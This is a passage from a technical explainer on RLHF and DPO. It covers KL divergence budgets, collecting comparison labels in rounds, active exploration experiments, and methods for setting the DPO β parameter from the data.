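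A larger improvement is possible if training lets the policy write better responses than any in the first dataset. Suppose a policy trained on 5,000 comparisons produces responses whose rewards have a higher average but the same spread as before, and the developer then collects 5,000 comparisons of those responses. Each round could raise the average reward by up to 4.3σ, for a total of 8.6σ, which by the first limit requires a divergence of at least 37 nats from the original model. A single round of 10,000 comparisons can use at most 9.9 nats. Collecting half the comparisons from the trained policy can therefore justify a larger budget than collecting them all from the original model, although this calculation is optimistic because the spread of rewards normally shrinks as a policy improves.

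In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, gold reward dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergences. They did so even when the reward model learned only from the latest round's labels, which covered the same number of prompts as the first round's, so having newer labels helped, not just having more of them. Continuing from the previous policy instead of restarting worked badly, because later rounds with better reward models often failed to repair a policy that had already overoptimised.

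Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested continuous collection at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on labels from a simulated annotator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. After every 64 labels, they updated both the reward model and the policy. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the outcome of every possible comparison. The annotator then labelled the pair for which the networks' predictions differed most.

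In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The ensemble's predictions agreed most on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would give the reward model almost no new information. They differed most on the pair "Neutral." and "positive".

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels on the starting model's responses. But the two methods differed in more than their labels. Earlier versions of continuous training improved and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal, which they did not do in the ordinary RLHF runs. They also pulled the policy towards a moving average of its own recent weights instead of a fixed reference model. They measured win rates, not divergence, so the results show that fewer labels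 were enough to match ordinary RLHF's win rate, but not how much the safe budget grew.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels collected this way would match a billion collected in advance. This prediction extends the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times the largest dataset they used, so a slightly different curve could change it greatly.

Theory offers some guidance on how to collect new labels. Kim and colleagues' result on training in rounds requires larger batches when the starting model has worse coverage of the ideal policy. Several methods try to reduce this dependence on coverage by seeking out uncertain responses. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus to the reward to steer collection towards uncertain but potentially valuable responses. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration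 for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, focus on the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

Earlier guarantees for such methods required a number of labels that grew exponentially with the range of rewards, so they are useless when one answer is clearly better than another. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents the first algorithm without this growth.

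### Setting β from the data

The joint law implies that β should change very little as a dataset grows. If proxy rewards are normally distributed with variance V, the divergence of the optimal policy is exactly V/(2β²). Setting this equal to log M gives

β = √( V / (2 log M) ).

That is 0.23 standard deviations of the proxy reward for 10,000 comparisons and 0.21 for 100,000, a reduction of 11%. A difference in reward scale between two reward models could easily have a larger effect.

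The methods developers have tried with DPO set β from the content of the pairs, not their number. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on how different the two responses are. With the original HH-RLHF pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. A larger β helped when they replaced the rejected responses with those of a small SFT model, which made the two responses easier to tell apart. They suggest that a small β leads to overfitting on easy pairs.

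Their method therefore raises β for batches that the policy already orders confidently:

β = β₀ × [ 1 + c × (average DPO margin in the batch − running average) ].

With β₀ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, a batch whose margin is 0.4 above the running average gets a β of 0.12. The method also filters out pairs with extreme margins, since a very large margin suggests that a pair is uninformative and a very negative margin suggests that it is mislabelled.

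The method in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* estimates how a slightly weaker or stronger penalty would affect each preference pair by extrapolating or interpolating between the current policy's next-token scores and the reference model's. It lowers β for a pair if a weaker penalty would separate the chosen response more clearly from the rejected one, and raises β if a stronger penalty would. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

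Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this method had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 43.4% with β-DPO and 40.3% with ordinary DPO. The last two figures come from other teams' reports, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

β-DPO raises β on pairs that the policy orders with high confidence, while the pair-by-pair method tends to raise it on pairs that the policy orders with low confidence. Both can still beat a fixed β because β also multiplies each pair's gradient, so a larger β gives a pair more weight at the start of training. An improvement from varying β may therefore come from this reweighting, and is not good evidence that the method has found how far the data justify moving the policy.
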